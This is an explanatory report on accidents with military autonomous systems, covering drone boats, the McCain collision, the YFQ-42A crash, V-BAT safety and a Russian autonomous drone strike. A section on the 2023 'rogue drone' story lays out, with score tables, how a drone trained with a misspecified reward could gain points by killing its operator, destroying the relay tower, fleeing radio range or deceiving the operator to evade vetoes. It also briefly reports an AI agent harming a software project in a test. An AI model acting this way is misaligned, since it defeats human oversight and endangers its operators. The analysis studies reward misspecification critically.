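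The July collision shows the drawback of the obvious remedy, cutting the engine whenever something looks wrong. A stalled boat is an obstacle, and every other boat in the group needs its position to avoid it.

### USS John S. McCain

Sailors can lose track of who is steering even on a crewed ship. On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain was overtaking a chemical tanker, the Alnic MC, in the Singapore Strait when it turned into the tanker's path. Ten of the destroyer's sailors died and 48 were injured. The destroyer had a full bridge crew, who controlled the steering and engines through touch screens, with no AI involved.

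According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019), the helmsman was controlling both the steering and the propellers when the captain ordered a neighbouring station, the lee helm, to take over the propellers. During the change, a sailor accidentally moved the steering to the lee helm too. The helmsman's controls stopped responding, and the crew believed that the steering had failed. The rudders worked throughout, but control of them had moved to the lee helm.

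The ship needed some starboard rudder to hold its course. Nobody was now applying any, so it began to turn to port. The lee helmsman then tried to slow the ship, but the two throttles were not linked, so only the port propeller slowed, which tightened the turn.

The accidental transfer was possible because the steering was in a backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard by letting one station take control without the other's agreement. According to *Machine Failing*, the captain used this mode because he had not been able to understand some of the automated functions during sea trials and had grown used to working without them.

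The bridge had an emergency button for this situation. Pressing it would have restored control and probably prevented the collision, according to one of the investigators' 27 findings, which the boating magazine PassageMaker reprinted. The crew had about three minutes to press it but did not. The bridge's written procedures did not describe how to transfer control between stations, the training had not ensured that sailors could do it, and several members of the watch were acutely tired.

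The McCain's crew had an emergency button but misunderstood what had gone wrong, which is a reason for caution about the button on the GARC. The towboat captain had no emergency control to use. Such controls work only if the people nearby can reach them, know what they do and realise in time that they need them.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as poor oversight by the Navy, which had led to the weak training and procedures. It also found that the touch-screen design made the crew's errors more likely. *Machine Failing* puts more weight on the design. Crews had been switching off the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident, and the Navy had modernised the system without consulting its own experts on how people use equipment. When the Navy surveyed crews afterwards, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls, and in 2019 the Navy announced that it would add physical throttles.

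### Other failures, and the record since

Besides the two accidents, a BlackSea boat went adrift in 2025 when its steering failed, and target-recognition software on drone boats failed during military drills that year, according to DroneXL. The recognition failure could matter most once the boats carry weapons, but DroneXL does not specify what the software got wrong. The Pentagon learned only after buying the GARC that the boat lacked the range for Pacific operations. Replicator delivered hundreds of drones by its deadline rather than thousands, and Manson writes that the program's creators were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed boat.

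The Navy kept buying drone boats despite the accidents. Military Times (2026) reported that its fleet of small drone boats had grown from four to hundreds within 2025. In March 2026 the Pentagon confirmed that GARCs were patrolling in the war with Iran and had logged more than 450 hours and 2,200 nautical miles there. Another GARC had recently become inoperable during a failed test in the Middle East, according to one anonymous source cited in *Exclusive-US deploys uncrewed drone boats in conflict with Iran* (Jeans, 2026).

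Those patrol figures are weak evidence of safety. They imply an average speed of about 5 knots, far gentler running than in the July collision. Even if nothing dangerous happened in 450 hours, the 3/n rule would exclude only failure rates worse than about one every 150 hours. The Pentagon did not say in its statement whether there were any failures.

Saronic's Corsair, apparently the model that stalled in July 2025, has since performed well in publicised operations. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that in June 2026 a Corsair helped rescue the crew of an Army Apache helicopter that had gone down off Oman. The two airmen climbed aboard the drone boat, and a helicopter later lifted them off. On 12 July three Corsairs struck the naval base at Bandar Abbas in Iran, in an attack run by US Central Command (CENTCOM) rather than the Navy. CENTCOM's *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance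 Facility in Iran* (2026) describes this as the first American use of sea drones in combat.

The Navy's own live-fire test came days later, at the RIMPAC exercise in the Pacific. A GARC with an explosive warhead blew a large hole at the waterline of a decommissioned assault ship, USS Peleliu, while a second GARC filmed it, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026). Just over a year earlier, at the time of the harbour accident, Replicator's creators had still balked at live ammunition. The test showed that the boat could reach a large abandoned hulk and that the warhead worked, but it did not test whether the boat could tell a warship from a ferry or what it would do if it lost contact with its operators.

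Losing contact with a drone boat matters more when it carries a warhead. In March 2026, an American-made AEGIR-W drone boat washed up on a Turkish Black Sea beach with a live warhead and its systems still active. Turkish specialists towed it about 4 kilometres out to sea and blew it up. It was the fifth uncontrolled drone boat found on Turkish shores since September 2025, and the earlier ones were Ukrainian. *US-made naval drone with active warhead washes up in northern Turkey* (Yaylali, 2026) does not identify the AEGIR-W's operator or explain why it went astray, so the incident should not be counted as a US Navy accident.

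Larger vessels are following. A Navy captain told a conference that DARPA's Sea Hunter and its sister ship Seahawk would "no longer be experimental vessels" in 2026 (Breaking Defense, 2026). At the end of October, *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats* (Seck, 2026) reported the first deployment of a medium-sized drone vessel.

There have been few reports of new Navy accidents in 2026. That is mildly encouraging, but the July collision became public only because somebody gave Reuters the videos. Public databases also lag behind events. The AI Incident Database added *Incident 1561* (2026), its entry on the June accident, a year after the event and based it on a single news report.

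### Are early failures what testing is for?

A Pentagon spokesperson defended the 2025 trials as part of a "competitive and iterative approach", and the McCain collision supports that view. Sailors' problems with the ship's touch screens should have been discovered in trials rather than in one of the world's busiest straits. A test revealed the GARC's weak safety lock, which caused no serious injury and led to a redesign. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the Navy would have to adapt its tactics as it learned what the boats could and could not do. The Maritime Executive pointed out that crewed boats also collide regularly, though a fair comparison would need collision rates per hour of operation for both types.

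Josh Richards goes further in CIMSEC's *Prototype Warfare* (2026), where he wants the Navy to put prototypes to sea repeatedly alongside destroyers and supply ships, so that sailors find out how to use them when communications degrade and whether the Navy asked for the right vessel. Trials of a single boat in calm water would reveal little about either.

This defence fits the July collision much better than the June accident. The July collision involved two boats with nobody aboard, whereas in June a crewed boat was towing a drone boat whose software was supposed to be off. Letting software fail at sea can be a reasonable way to learn about it, but no experiment was needed to show that a towed boat is dangerous if its engine starts. The ordinary hazard analysis that the US military already requires should have identified that danger before anyone left the dock.

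The defence also depends on the Navy finding faults before it buys many boats, and on others hearing about them. BlackSea had delivered more than 100 GARCs by August 2025. Manson reports that rival companies began sharing safety lessons after the June accident, which is a real gain. But the Navy's public account of that accident is only a few sentences long, whereas 27 findings were published on the McCain collision.

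Gassler told the senators in April 2026 that the Navy was "no longer experimenting" with these systems, that engineering was no longer the constraint, and that it had received some boats within a week. If the Navy is past experimenting, it can no longer excuse failures as part of that process. But the claim may be premature, which would mean that crews are relying on prototypes.

The next large purchase will depend on short trials. Seven companies have been testing medium-sized vessels at sea in demonstrations due to end in December 2026. Each company that finishes will receive $15 million and become eligible for production orders. The Navy wants a vessel that can travel 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots, which takes 100 hours. Completing one voyage of that length without a dangerous failure would rule out only failure rates higher than about one every 33 hours.

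## The YFQ-42A crash and the V-BAT drone's accident record

The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets about as fast as the Navy is buying uncrewed boats. Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) describes these Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) as semi-autonomous drones that fly alongside crewed fighters such as the F-35. They carry extra sensors and weapons and take on risks that pilots would otherwise face. The first two types are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. A YFQ-42A crashed in April 2026, and General Atomics blamed the autopilot.

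### Flight software and mission software

A CCA carries two sets of software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026). Flight autonomy, which includes the autopilot, handles the basics of flying. Mission autonomy, the "AI pilot", turns a person's basic direction into specific manoeuvres. If a fighter pilot tells the drone to patrol an area, the mission software might choose a left turn at a certain height and speed. The flight software would then work out how far to move each control surface.

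Different companies can write the autopilot and the mission software. General Atomics developed the YFQ-42A's autopilot, while Shield AI and Collins Aerospace were developing mission autonomy for the programme. Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril's YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) announced that the company's mission software, Hivemind, had flown on Anduril's drone in February. The Air Force owns the architecture that connects the software to the aircraft, so it can change suppliers without starting again.

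The separation also has a safety benefit, because the flight software can limit the AI pilot's commands. If the AI pilot commands a turn that would break the wings, the autopilot can make a gentler one. But the AI pilot flies the aircraft through the autopilot, so it may be unable to save the aircraft when the autopilot is wrong.

### The crash of 6 April 2026

The YFQ-42A crashed at about 1 pm, shortly after taking off from a company-owned airport in the California desert, according to General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026). The crash destroyed the aircraft but hurt nobody. The company paused flights and reviewed the accident jointly with the Air Force.

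The published finding is a single phrase in General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), which attributes the crash to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". Engineers changed the software, technical authorities endorsed the changes, and flights resumed after about six weeks. Defense One (2026) dates the return to 20 May, a day before the company's announcement.

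Neither the company nor the Air Force appears to have published a full investigation report. The phrase "miscalculation for" could mean that the autopilot calculated the wrong weight and balance, or that it had the right values but calculated the wrong commands from them. It is also unclear how large the error was and whether a simulator could have revealed it. By contrast, the British inquiry into the second Watchkeeper crash published the exact rule that had failed.

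### Why wrong weight and balance can bring down an aircraft

An aircraft in flight rotates about its centre of gravity, the point at which it would balance. When a gust tips the nose up, the wings and tail produce extra lift, which acts at a point called the neutral point. If the centre of gravity is ahead of the neutral point, the extra lift pushes the nose back down. If the centre of gravity is behind the neutral point, the extra lift pushes the nose up further. A computer can keep such an aircraft under control by constantly moving the control surfaces, but it has to move them by the right amounts.

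David Alexander, president of the General Atomics division that builds the drone, discussed the autopilot with Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. Trimble describes it as a "non-linear inversion" autopilot. In general, this type of controller contains a mathematical model of the aircraft and runs it backwards. An ordinary model predicts how the aircraft will move when the control surfaces move, whereas an inverted one starts with the desired movement and calculates what the control surfaces must do. In a simplified version, the turning force (moment) they must supply to raise the nose is

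*M* = *Iα* + *Ld*,

where *I* is the aircraft's resistance to rotation, *α* is the desired angular acceleration, *L* is the lift, and *d* is the distance from the centre of gravity back to the point where the lift acts. Weight affects *I* and *L*, and the centre of gravity determines *d*.

Suppose a 4-tonne drone's centre of gravity is 10 centimetres behind the position set in its autopilot. In level flight its lift is about 39,000 newtons, so the control surfaces apply 3,900 newton-metres too much nose-up torque. If the drone's moment of inertia in pitch, *I*, is 10,000 kilogram square metres, the nose will be almost 3 degrees too high after half a second and 11 degrees after a second, unless something corrects it. These figures are invented and are not the YFQ-42A's.

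Normally, sensors detect the unwanted rotation and the autopilot corrects it, so small errors tend to make an aircraft fly less precisely rather than crash. A large error may need more correction than the control surfaces can provide. Corrections can also be too strong. If the autopilot's value for *I* is 50% too high, every correction will be 50% too strong, and with a slight delay in the controls, the aircraft may swing further each time.

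A wrong weight also gives the computer the wrong stall speed, which is the slowest speed at which the aircraft can stay up. An aircraft 20% heavier than the computer's figure stalls at a speed about 10% higher than the computer allows for. All of these errors are more dangerous just after take-off, when the aircraft is close to the ground and flying slowly. At half the speed, a control surface produces only a quarter of the force. Any of these errors could explain a crash shortly after take-off, but nobody has published which one caused this crash.

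### A new autopilot and a quick return to flight

Alexander said that the company's standard autopilot had flown almost 700,000 sorties and 9.3 million hours, but on long-endurance drones that do not manoeuvre hard. The YFQ-42A needed a new autopilot for sharp, fighter-like turns, which had flown only about 43 times. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, one crash in 43 flights is consistent with a true crash rate as high as one in nine flights. The older autopilot's millions of hours may show that General Atomics can write good flight software, but they are weak evidence about the new one.

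"The customer says move quick, and we're moving quick," Alexander told Trimble. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter purchasing, said the programme was set up to learn, including by "failing forward". The Air Force argues that it is better to take risks in testing than in operations. This is a reasonable defence, since nobody was aboard and nobody was hurt. It would be weaker if ground testing could have found the fault, and weight and balance are basic enough that private pilots work them out before taking off. Without a fuller report, outsiders cannot tell whether engineers learned something from the crash that they could only have learned from a flight.

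The crash did not delay production. On 17 June, less than four weeks after flights resumed, the Air Force awarded production contracts for both drones, four months ahead of schedule. It wants more than 150 by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. The General Atomics drone first flew in August 2025, according to AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*, so it went from first flight to a production order in about ten months, including the six-week pause.

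The mission software is on a separate schedule. Six companies can compete for that work over six years, starting with Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. The Air Force plans to choose one main supplier by summer 2027.

In early December, Singsit (2026) reported in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* that the General Atomics drone had fired an air-to-air missile in an Air Force test. An AIM-120 weighs roughly 160 kilograms, so releasing one suddenly changes the aircraft's weight and usually its balance. The launch was therefore a relevant test of the autopilot, though a single launch is not much evidence of reliability.

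### Reuters' findings on the V-BAT

Shield AI also makes the V-BAT, a surveillance drone that takes off upright from its tail and then tilts to fly like an aeroplane. Reuters investigated the drone's safety in a June 2026 article, which Carrier Management (2026) republished in full. The reporters interviewed 21 former employees, industry executives and investors, and reviewed a whistleblower complaint, a lawsuit and company presentations.

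Two people with knowledge of the matter said that crashes during testing or training had destroyed more than 50 of about 200 upgraded V-BATs in Shield AI's internal fleet over 18 months. One crash started a grass fire in Texas that burned more than 40 acres. In February 2026 the company announced a several-week pause in flights to find the causes of a run of crashes.

The drone's propeller has also injured two people. During a Navy test in April 2024, a V-BAT tipped over, and a serviceman who rushed to catch it grabbed the propeller and lost the tops of three fingers. Mathews (2025), in *Shield AI took its drones from the 'Batcave' to the battlefield*, obtained a summary of the Navy's investigation through a records request. The Navy found that Shield AI's pre-flight briefing didn't include enough emergency instructions and that its training for tip-overs had no practical exercises. The company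 then added a warning near the propeller and hands-on training, and later a way for the drone to launch and land without anyone's help.

On 12 May 2026, during a Shield AI training exercise on a boat off Texas, a V-BAT propeller severed two of a Romanian Navy official's fingers and fractured a third. Shield AI blamed a violation of safety procedures, not a defect, but did not specify the violation. Romania's defence ministry said it was too early to assign fault. Even if someone broke a rule, two similar injuries in about two years suggest that warnings and procedures are not enough to keep hands away from the propeller.

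The near-collision happened in July 2025, during a test of a new system for detecting and avoiding other aircraft. Two employees were in a Cessna near a V-BAT, with the young son of one of them aboard, and had to steer away when they realised the drone had not detected them. A lawsuit by Jacob Miller, a former product manager, alleges that the flight was unauthorised, that the evasive manoeuvre injured the child, and that the company refused to report it (Claims Journal, 2026). A test team can keep the two aircraft at different heights so that a detection failure does not put them on a collision course. The pilot's swerve suggests that the aircraft in this test were not kept far enough apart.

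### Shield AI's reply

Shield AI told Reuters that it had a strong safety record, that "operational mishaps are common" for drones like the V-BAT, and that the aircraft had flown 18,000 hours since 2019. It did not comment on crashes in its internal fleet, but said customers had experienced only 10 operational mishaps since early 2025. It said Miller's claims lacked merit and it would fight them.

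Jeff Mabry, the new head of the V-BAT programme and a former military test pilot, gave a longer defence in Shield AI's *V-BAT* (2026). He pointed out that a mishap is any event involving injury, property damage or a need for repair, so not every mishap is a crash. Most V-BAT mishaps, he said, cause minor damage that engineers quickly repair, and people should judge each one in light of the type of aircraft, the purpose of the test and the conditions. He said staff were free to speak up about safety, and cited a perfect pass rate in government audits, six years of airworthiness certifications, more than 13,000 missions and a readiness rate above 98%.

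After the 2024 injury, Shield AI's finance chief told CFO Dive that the company had passed two government safety audits and invested hundreds of millions of dollars in the drone's safety and reliability. Shield AI (2025) also announced that the upgraded V-BAT had met every requirement in four days of US Coast Guard tests aboard a cutter.

Some of this is persuasive. A test fleet exists partly to find faults, so it will crash more often than aircraft in routine service. The Coast Guard's result came from a real ship, although even four full days in the air without a failure would rule out only failure rates worse than about one every 32 hours. The readiness rate is less relevant, because it measures how often an aircraft is available to fly, not how often it lands safely. Mabry's point about definitions does not answer the main charge, because Reuters counted aircraft destroyed in crashes.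 If most mishaps cause only minor damage and more than 50 have destroyed the aircraft, there must have been more than 100 mishaps in total.

### How high is the crash rate?

Fifty crashes in 18,000 hours would be one every 360 hours, or more than 277 per 100,000 hours. If the 18,000 hours include the internal fleet's flights, the true rate is higher, because the hours go back to 2019 and the crashes all happened within 18 months. But the total may cover only customer flights, in which case the internal fleet's hours are unknown and the rate could be lower.

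The table shows how the result changes with the hours the internal fleet flew in those 18 months, assuming exactly 50 crashes. The first row gives the total if the V-BAT's 18,000 hours had been spread evenly since the start of 2019.

| Hours flown by the internal fleet in 18 months | Average per aircraft, for a fleet of 200 | Crashes per 100,000 hours | Hours per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | 18 | About 1,390 | 72 |
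| 9,000 | 45 | About 560 | 180 |
| 18,000 | 90 | About 280 | 360 |
| 36,000 | 180 | About 140 | 720 |

The last row is possible only if the company's 18,000 hours exclude at least some of the internal fleet's flying. The company's other figures do not show whether they do. Mabry gives a total of 13,000 missions but also an average of more than 10 flight operations a day since 2019, which would be over 23,000 even if the count began at the end of that year, though "missions" and "flight operations" may mean different things. Shield AI could clear this up by publishing the internal fleet's hours.

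Comparisons with other aircraft can mislead because definitions differ. On the US Air Force scale described earlier, a mishap without a death is catastrophic only if it costs at least $10 million. A V-BAT costs about $1 million, so destroying one would not count, whereas destroying most crewed jets would. The Watchkeeper is a closer comparison, but its hourly loss rate can't be reliably calculated without the fleet's actual flying hours. Roughly one in eleven Watchkeepers was lost in crashes in under four years, compared with about one in four of Shield AI's internal V-BATs in 18 months. Even this comparison is rough, because it ignores how much each aircraft flew and how risky the flights were.

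A high crash rate may be acceptable for a cheap drone flown over an empty range. One crash every 360 flight hours adds about $2,800 per hour in lost aircraft, which a company might accept in return for faster development. How often a crash endangers someone matters more for safety, but the published figures do not include this.

### Who checks a contractor's accident reports?

Shield AI writes and reviews its own report after each V-BAT crash. Miller alleges in his whistleblower complaint that staff falsified or removed data in these reports to make the drone look better, and that the company used the revised data to help win contracts with the US Navy's aviation command and several foreign customers. He says in his lawsuit that the company removed him from its Mishap Review Board after he complained about safety. Reuters also heard that at least three employees who had raised safety concerns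 in the previous 18 months had left or been fired.

None of this has been proved in court. Miller is suing the company. Reuters reports his allegation that Shield AI fired him, but Claims Journal reports that the company put him on leave in December and that he left the following spring. The figure of three employees also includes both dismissals and departures, and the departures may have had other causes. Shield AI hired a law firm to investigate claims about air safety and a hostile workplace, but Reuters could not learn what the firm concluded.

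Shield AI has a financial reason to keep accidents quiet. It told Mathews that the 2024 injury had delayed customers' decisions, and blamed the injury for 2025 revenue of $300 million, against a target of $400 million. Customers have good reason not to rely on a contractor's own summaries when the contractor could lose sales by reporting accidents openly. This does not show that Shield AI falsified anything.

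One remedy is to give customers the raw flight data directly, along with a list of every flight and every aircraft lost. Customers can also take part in investigations, as the Air Force did after the YFQ-42A crash. Joint investigation is a better check on the contractor, but the Air Force also wanted the programme to move quickly, so it had its own interest in the outcome. Publishing the findings would let people outside both organisations judge them.

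### Which of these failures involved AI?

Nothing published about the YFQ-42A crash suggests that the AI pilot or any learned component contributed to it. The crash is still indirectly relevant to AI, because engineers hope to make learned pilots safer by using conventional software to keep them within limits, as in the X-62A flight tests. This works only if the conventional software is correct.

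The V-BAT injuries are even weaker evidence about AI, because the propeller of a remotely piloted drone would have done the same damage. The OECD's *Shield AI's V-BAT Drone Causes Injuries Amid Safety Concerns* (2026), an automated entry in its incident monitor, nevertheless labels them an AI incident on the grounds that the V-BAT is an AI system. Anyone who counts such entries to measure the harm AI causes will overestimate it.

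The 50 or more crashes are harder to judge because their causes are not public. Rosenberg (2025), in *Navy League 2025*, reports that the upgraded V-BAT had a new engine and landing gear as well as new autonomy features, so the timing of the crashes does not help to tell software faults from hardware faults. Autonomy has probably prevented some losses. The first V-BATs that Shield AI sent to Ukraine did not have Hivemind and could not cope with Russian jamming. After about eight months of work to add Hivemind, the drone passed a two-day trial against seven jammers.

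The near-collision with the Cessna is the clearest failure of an autonomous function, since the drone was supposed to detect the other aircraft and did not. The accounts do not specify whether the fault was in a sensor, hand-written rules or a trained network.

Miller also alleges in the complaint that Shield AI told the Greek military that a V-BAT was flying autonomously when a person was piloting it. If that is true, Greek officials were judging the software by a human pilot's performance, and might later have trusted it in conditions where nobody had shown that it worked.

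Shield AI told the Indian government in 2025 that it expected to use the V-BAT's flight controls in the X-BAT, a much larger combat jet that will cost about $30 million. The jet will differ greatly from the V-BAT in weight, balance and thrust, so the V-BAT's flying hours will be limited evidence that the controls are safe in it. Asked about the reliance on V-BAT technology, a Pentagon spokesperson told Reuters that the department's mandate was to "embrace risk, break things" and deliver quickly. *Prototype X-BAT VTOL 'Fighter' Drone Unveiled* (Trevithick, 2026) showed the first prototype in November. Shield AI planned to start flight tests at the end of 2026 with vertical take-offs and landings, according to TechRadar's *US Navy could see first VTOL X-BAT UAV* (2026).

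## The imagined rogue drone of 2023 and the Zaporizhzhia strike of 2026

In the accidents described so far, software assessed a situation incorrectly, a person misunderstood the software, or both. None involved a machine that acted against its operators to finish its task. The best-known story about such a machine, told by a US Air Force colonel in 2023, describes events that never happened. In 2026, a Russian drone that nobody was steering killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, but it was not acting against its operators' instructions.

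### How the story spread

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone hunted surface-to-air missile sites. The drone earned points for destroying sites, but a human operator made the final decision on each attack. According to the Society's summary of the talk, reproduced in The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"*, the drone killed the operator because the operator's vetoes were costing it points. When the trainers began deducting points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

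The story went viral at the start of June. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) describes a tweet, shared hundreds of times, with a screenshot of the Society's summary. On 2 June the Society added a notice in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke". He had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military that the Air Force had never run, although he still thought the outcome plausible. *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (Demarest, 2023) reports that an Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such simulation had taken place. PC Gamer corrected its headline to *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all*, but the page's web address still contains the original claim.

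The War Zone pointed out that a press office at headquarters might not know about every virtual test at Eglin, the Florida base where Hamilton worked. That became a much weaker reason for doubt after Hamilton himself withdrew the story. Full Fact could not check which simulations the Air Force had run or find out who had devised the thought experiment. The story is therefore not evidence of how drones behave, but its argument can still be checked.

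### Why escaping a veto could pay

The argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which developers let software try actions in a simulator, award points for the results, and adjust the software to make high-scoring actions more likely. Reward misspecification means awarding points for something other than what the developers want.

Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys and none for obeying its operator, who vetoes 3 of 10 sites. The drone earns 70 points if it obeys, but it can earn 100 if it first stops the vetoes from arriving and then destroys all ten sites. Training therefore favours blocking the vetoes, even though the designers wanted the drone to obey.

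If the trainers deducted 50 points for killing the operator, the drone would earn 50 by doing so, less than by obeying. Any penalty above 30 would be enough to make obeying score higher. But the penalty would not apply to destroying the tower. The table shows the scores under several rules, assuming the drone escapes before the first veto and loses no time or weapons doing so.

| Scoring rule | Obeys | Kills the operator | Destroys the tower | Flies out of radio range |
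|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points per site destroyed | 70 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Same, minus 50 for killing the operator | 70 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Same, minus 50 for destroying the tower as well | 70 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 10 points per approved site destroyed | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last rule works better because the drone gets no points for anything it does after cutting itself off. But if the drone can influence what the operator sees, it can still get 100 points by making all ten sites look like ones the operator would approve.

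The drone also gains more by escaping when the operator vetoes more sites. It gains only 10 points if the operator vetoes one site in ten, but 50 if the operator vetoes five. A penalty large enough for a lenient operator may therefore be too small for a strict one.

Escaping usually has a downside too. If the drone carries ten missiles and fires one at the tower, it can score at most 90 points. If a failed attempt also ends the mission with no points, attacking the tower has a higher expected score than obeying only when the attempt is more than 78% likely to succeed.

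### What a real drone would need

Hamilton's account leaves out how the veto worked. The story makes sense only if the drone fires unless it receives a "no" and must obey any "no" it receives. If it needed approval to fire, it could not fire at the operator, and killing the operator would only stop further approvals. If it could ignore a "no", it would have no reason to attack anybody. Patriot's automatic mode works the same way as the drone in the story. Requiring approval for every shot, as Patriot's semi-automatic mode does, would remove the reason to attack the link.

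Someone would also have to program the simulator so that the drone could kill the operator and destroy the tower, and so that the vetoes stopped when it did. Software that learns by trial and error would then have to hit the tower by chance before it could learn that doing so raised its score.

A system that can reason about its situation might not need the practice. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that a language-model agent had taken harmful actions against a real software project during a test.

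A drone normally receives the points only in training, but it keeps whatever habits it learned there when it enters service. For Hamilton's scenario to happen outside a simulator, the drone would have to learn during training to attack towers, testers would have to miss the habit, and the habit would have to carry over to real towers, which look different from simulated ones.

Finally, the imagined attack could succeed only if nothing outside the learned software could stop it. The War Zone asked why designers would rely on deducting points when they could block attacks on friendly forces, for example with a geofence, a boundary that the software cannot cross or fire across. A fixed no-fire zone around the operator works whatever the scoring rule. But it protects only what its designers include, and a designer who forgot to penalise attacks on the tower might also forget to fence it off.

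### The AlphaDogfight contest

A real contest in 2020 supports part of the argument. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, AI agents fought each other in simulated F-16s armed only with guns. The winning agent, built by Heron Systems, a small company that Shield AI later bought, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. It repeatedly used head-on gun attacks, in which two jets fly straight at each other while firing.

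Training rules for human pilots forbid these head-on attacks because the jets may collide. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 400 knots each cover the last kilometre in about two and a half seconds. The contest allowed such attacks, so training an agent to win did not discourage them. The agent also had exact data on its opponent's position, which makes a head-on shot much easier to aim.

This is a mild case of misspecification. The agent broke no rule of the contest, and in a real war a head-on shot might be worth the risk. The contest had no operator with a veto, so it is not evidence that software would learn to cut off its supervisor. It does show that training can produce tactics that an air force has banned for its own pilots because nobody put the ban into the simulation.

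### The strike of 6 July 2026

The Molniya is a small, mass-produced Russian fixed-wing attack drone. On 6 July 2026, one flew into Zaporizhzhia with about five others, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which draws on a New York Times investigation published in August. Russian operators had launched the drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. The drones had no radio link, so nobody could steer them or call them back.

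The operators had chosen the petrol station, but the drone's software picked the exact point to hit as the drone approached. It selected a type of target it had learned to recognise, most likely propane tanks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the aircraft failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The strike killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

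Reports from the day differ on where the drone hit. Shpodareva (2026), in *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі*, cites the regional governor, Ivan Fedorov, as saying that a drone had struck the grounds of the petrol station and damaged cars. This early account may have been imprecise, or it may have described a different drone. Fedorov also said that Russian forces had been attacking petrol stations in the city since the morning, according to Irtafax's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви*, which also reports that Ukrainian forces brought down 58 drones over Zaporizhzhia within a day. With so many drones in the air, linking the deaths to one of them requires physical evidence.

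### How investigators know what they report

The evidence comes from Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators who examined wreckage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists their reasons for thinking the drones were fully autonomous. The drones had video cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and the group transmitted no radio signals. Inside, investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software. It was unencrypted, so they could view the stored terrain images that kept the drone on course and read code showing which types of object it would attack.

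These findings vary in strength. The missing antenna shows that nobody was steering the drone, but, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes, a drone flying a preset route to fixed coordinates would not need one either. The minicomputer shows that the drone could have analysed its camera images. Only the code relates directly to how the drone chose a target, and it shows what the software could recognise but not what this drone had locked on to when it hit the wall. The claim that it was heading for propane tanks is inferred from the code and the destination.

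It is also unclear which findings come from the drone that killed the three people. Ukrainian officials told the Times that its minicomputer was unencrypted, but the article does not show its wreckage. The reporters saw two other drones, which had failed to explode. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own product. This is good evidence about those two drones but weaker evidence about the one that killed people. A recording from the fatal drone's camera, or a log of what its software had selected, would settle much of this, but nobody has published either.

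Ukraine has an interest in publicising Russian weapons of this kind, and the later press reports mostly repeat the Times. But some of the evidence is older than the strike, so Ukrainian officials did not invent the weapon afterwards to explain the deaths. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence ministry, had described a Molniya with only a camera and a computer aboard. *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported on 3 July, three days before the deaths, that Russia was using the autonomous version in large numbers in the region.

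The earlier accounts do not fully agree. Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* describes the same two stages of flight, following preset waypoints and then searching for a target, but identifies the computer as a FlyCore FC-202. Russia may be flying more than one version, or someone may have misidentified the board.

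Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. According to Rzeczpospolita, her judgement depends on the findings being confirmed. Her claim is limited to Russian drones and civilian deaths. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024.

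### Recognition, flight path and the decision to launch

Nothing published about the strike indicates a recognition failure, in which the software would have mistaken one thing for another, such as a water tank for a propane tank. If the software picked out the propane tanks, it did what its developers had trained it to do. Software trained to recognise tanks does not check whether people are standing beside them unless the developers also train it to look for people and hold off.

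Target recognition could still fail in later attacks, partly because of Ukraine's defences. Tom's Hardware reports that people in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the software. The sheeting may save the tanks, but a drone that cannot find one might attack whatever looks most like one.

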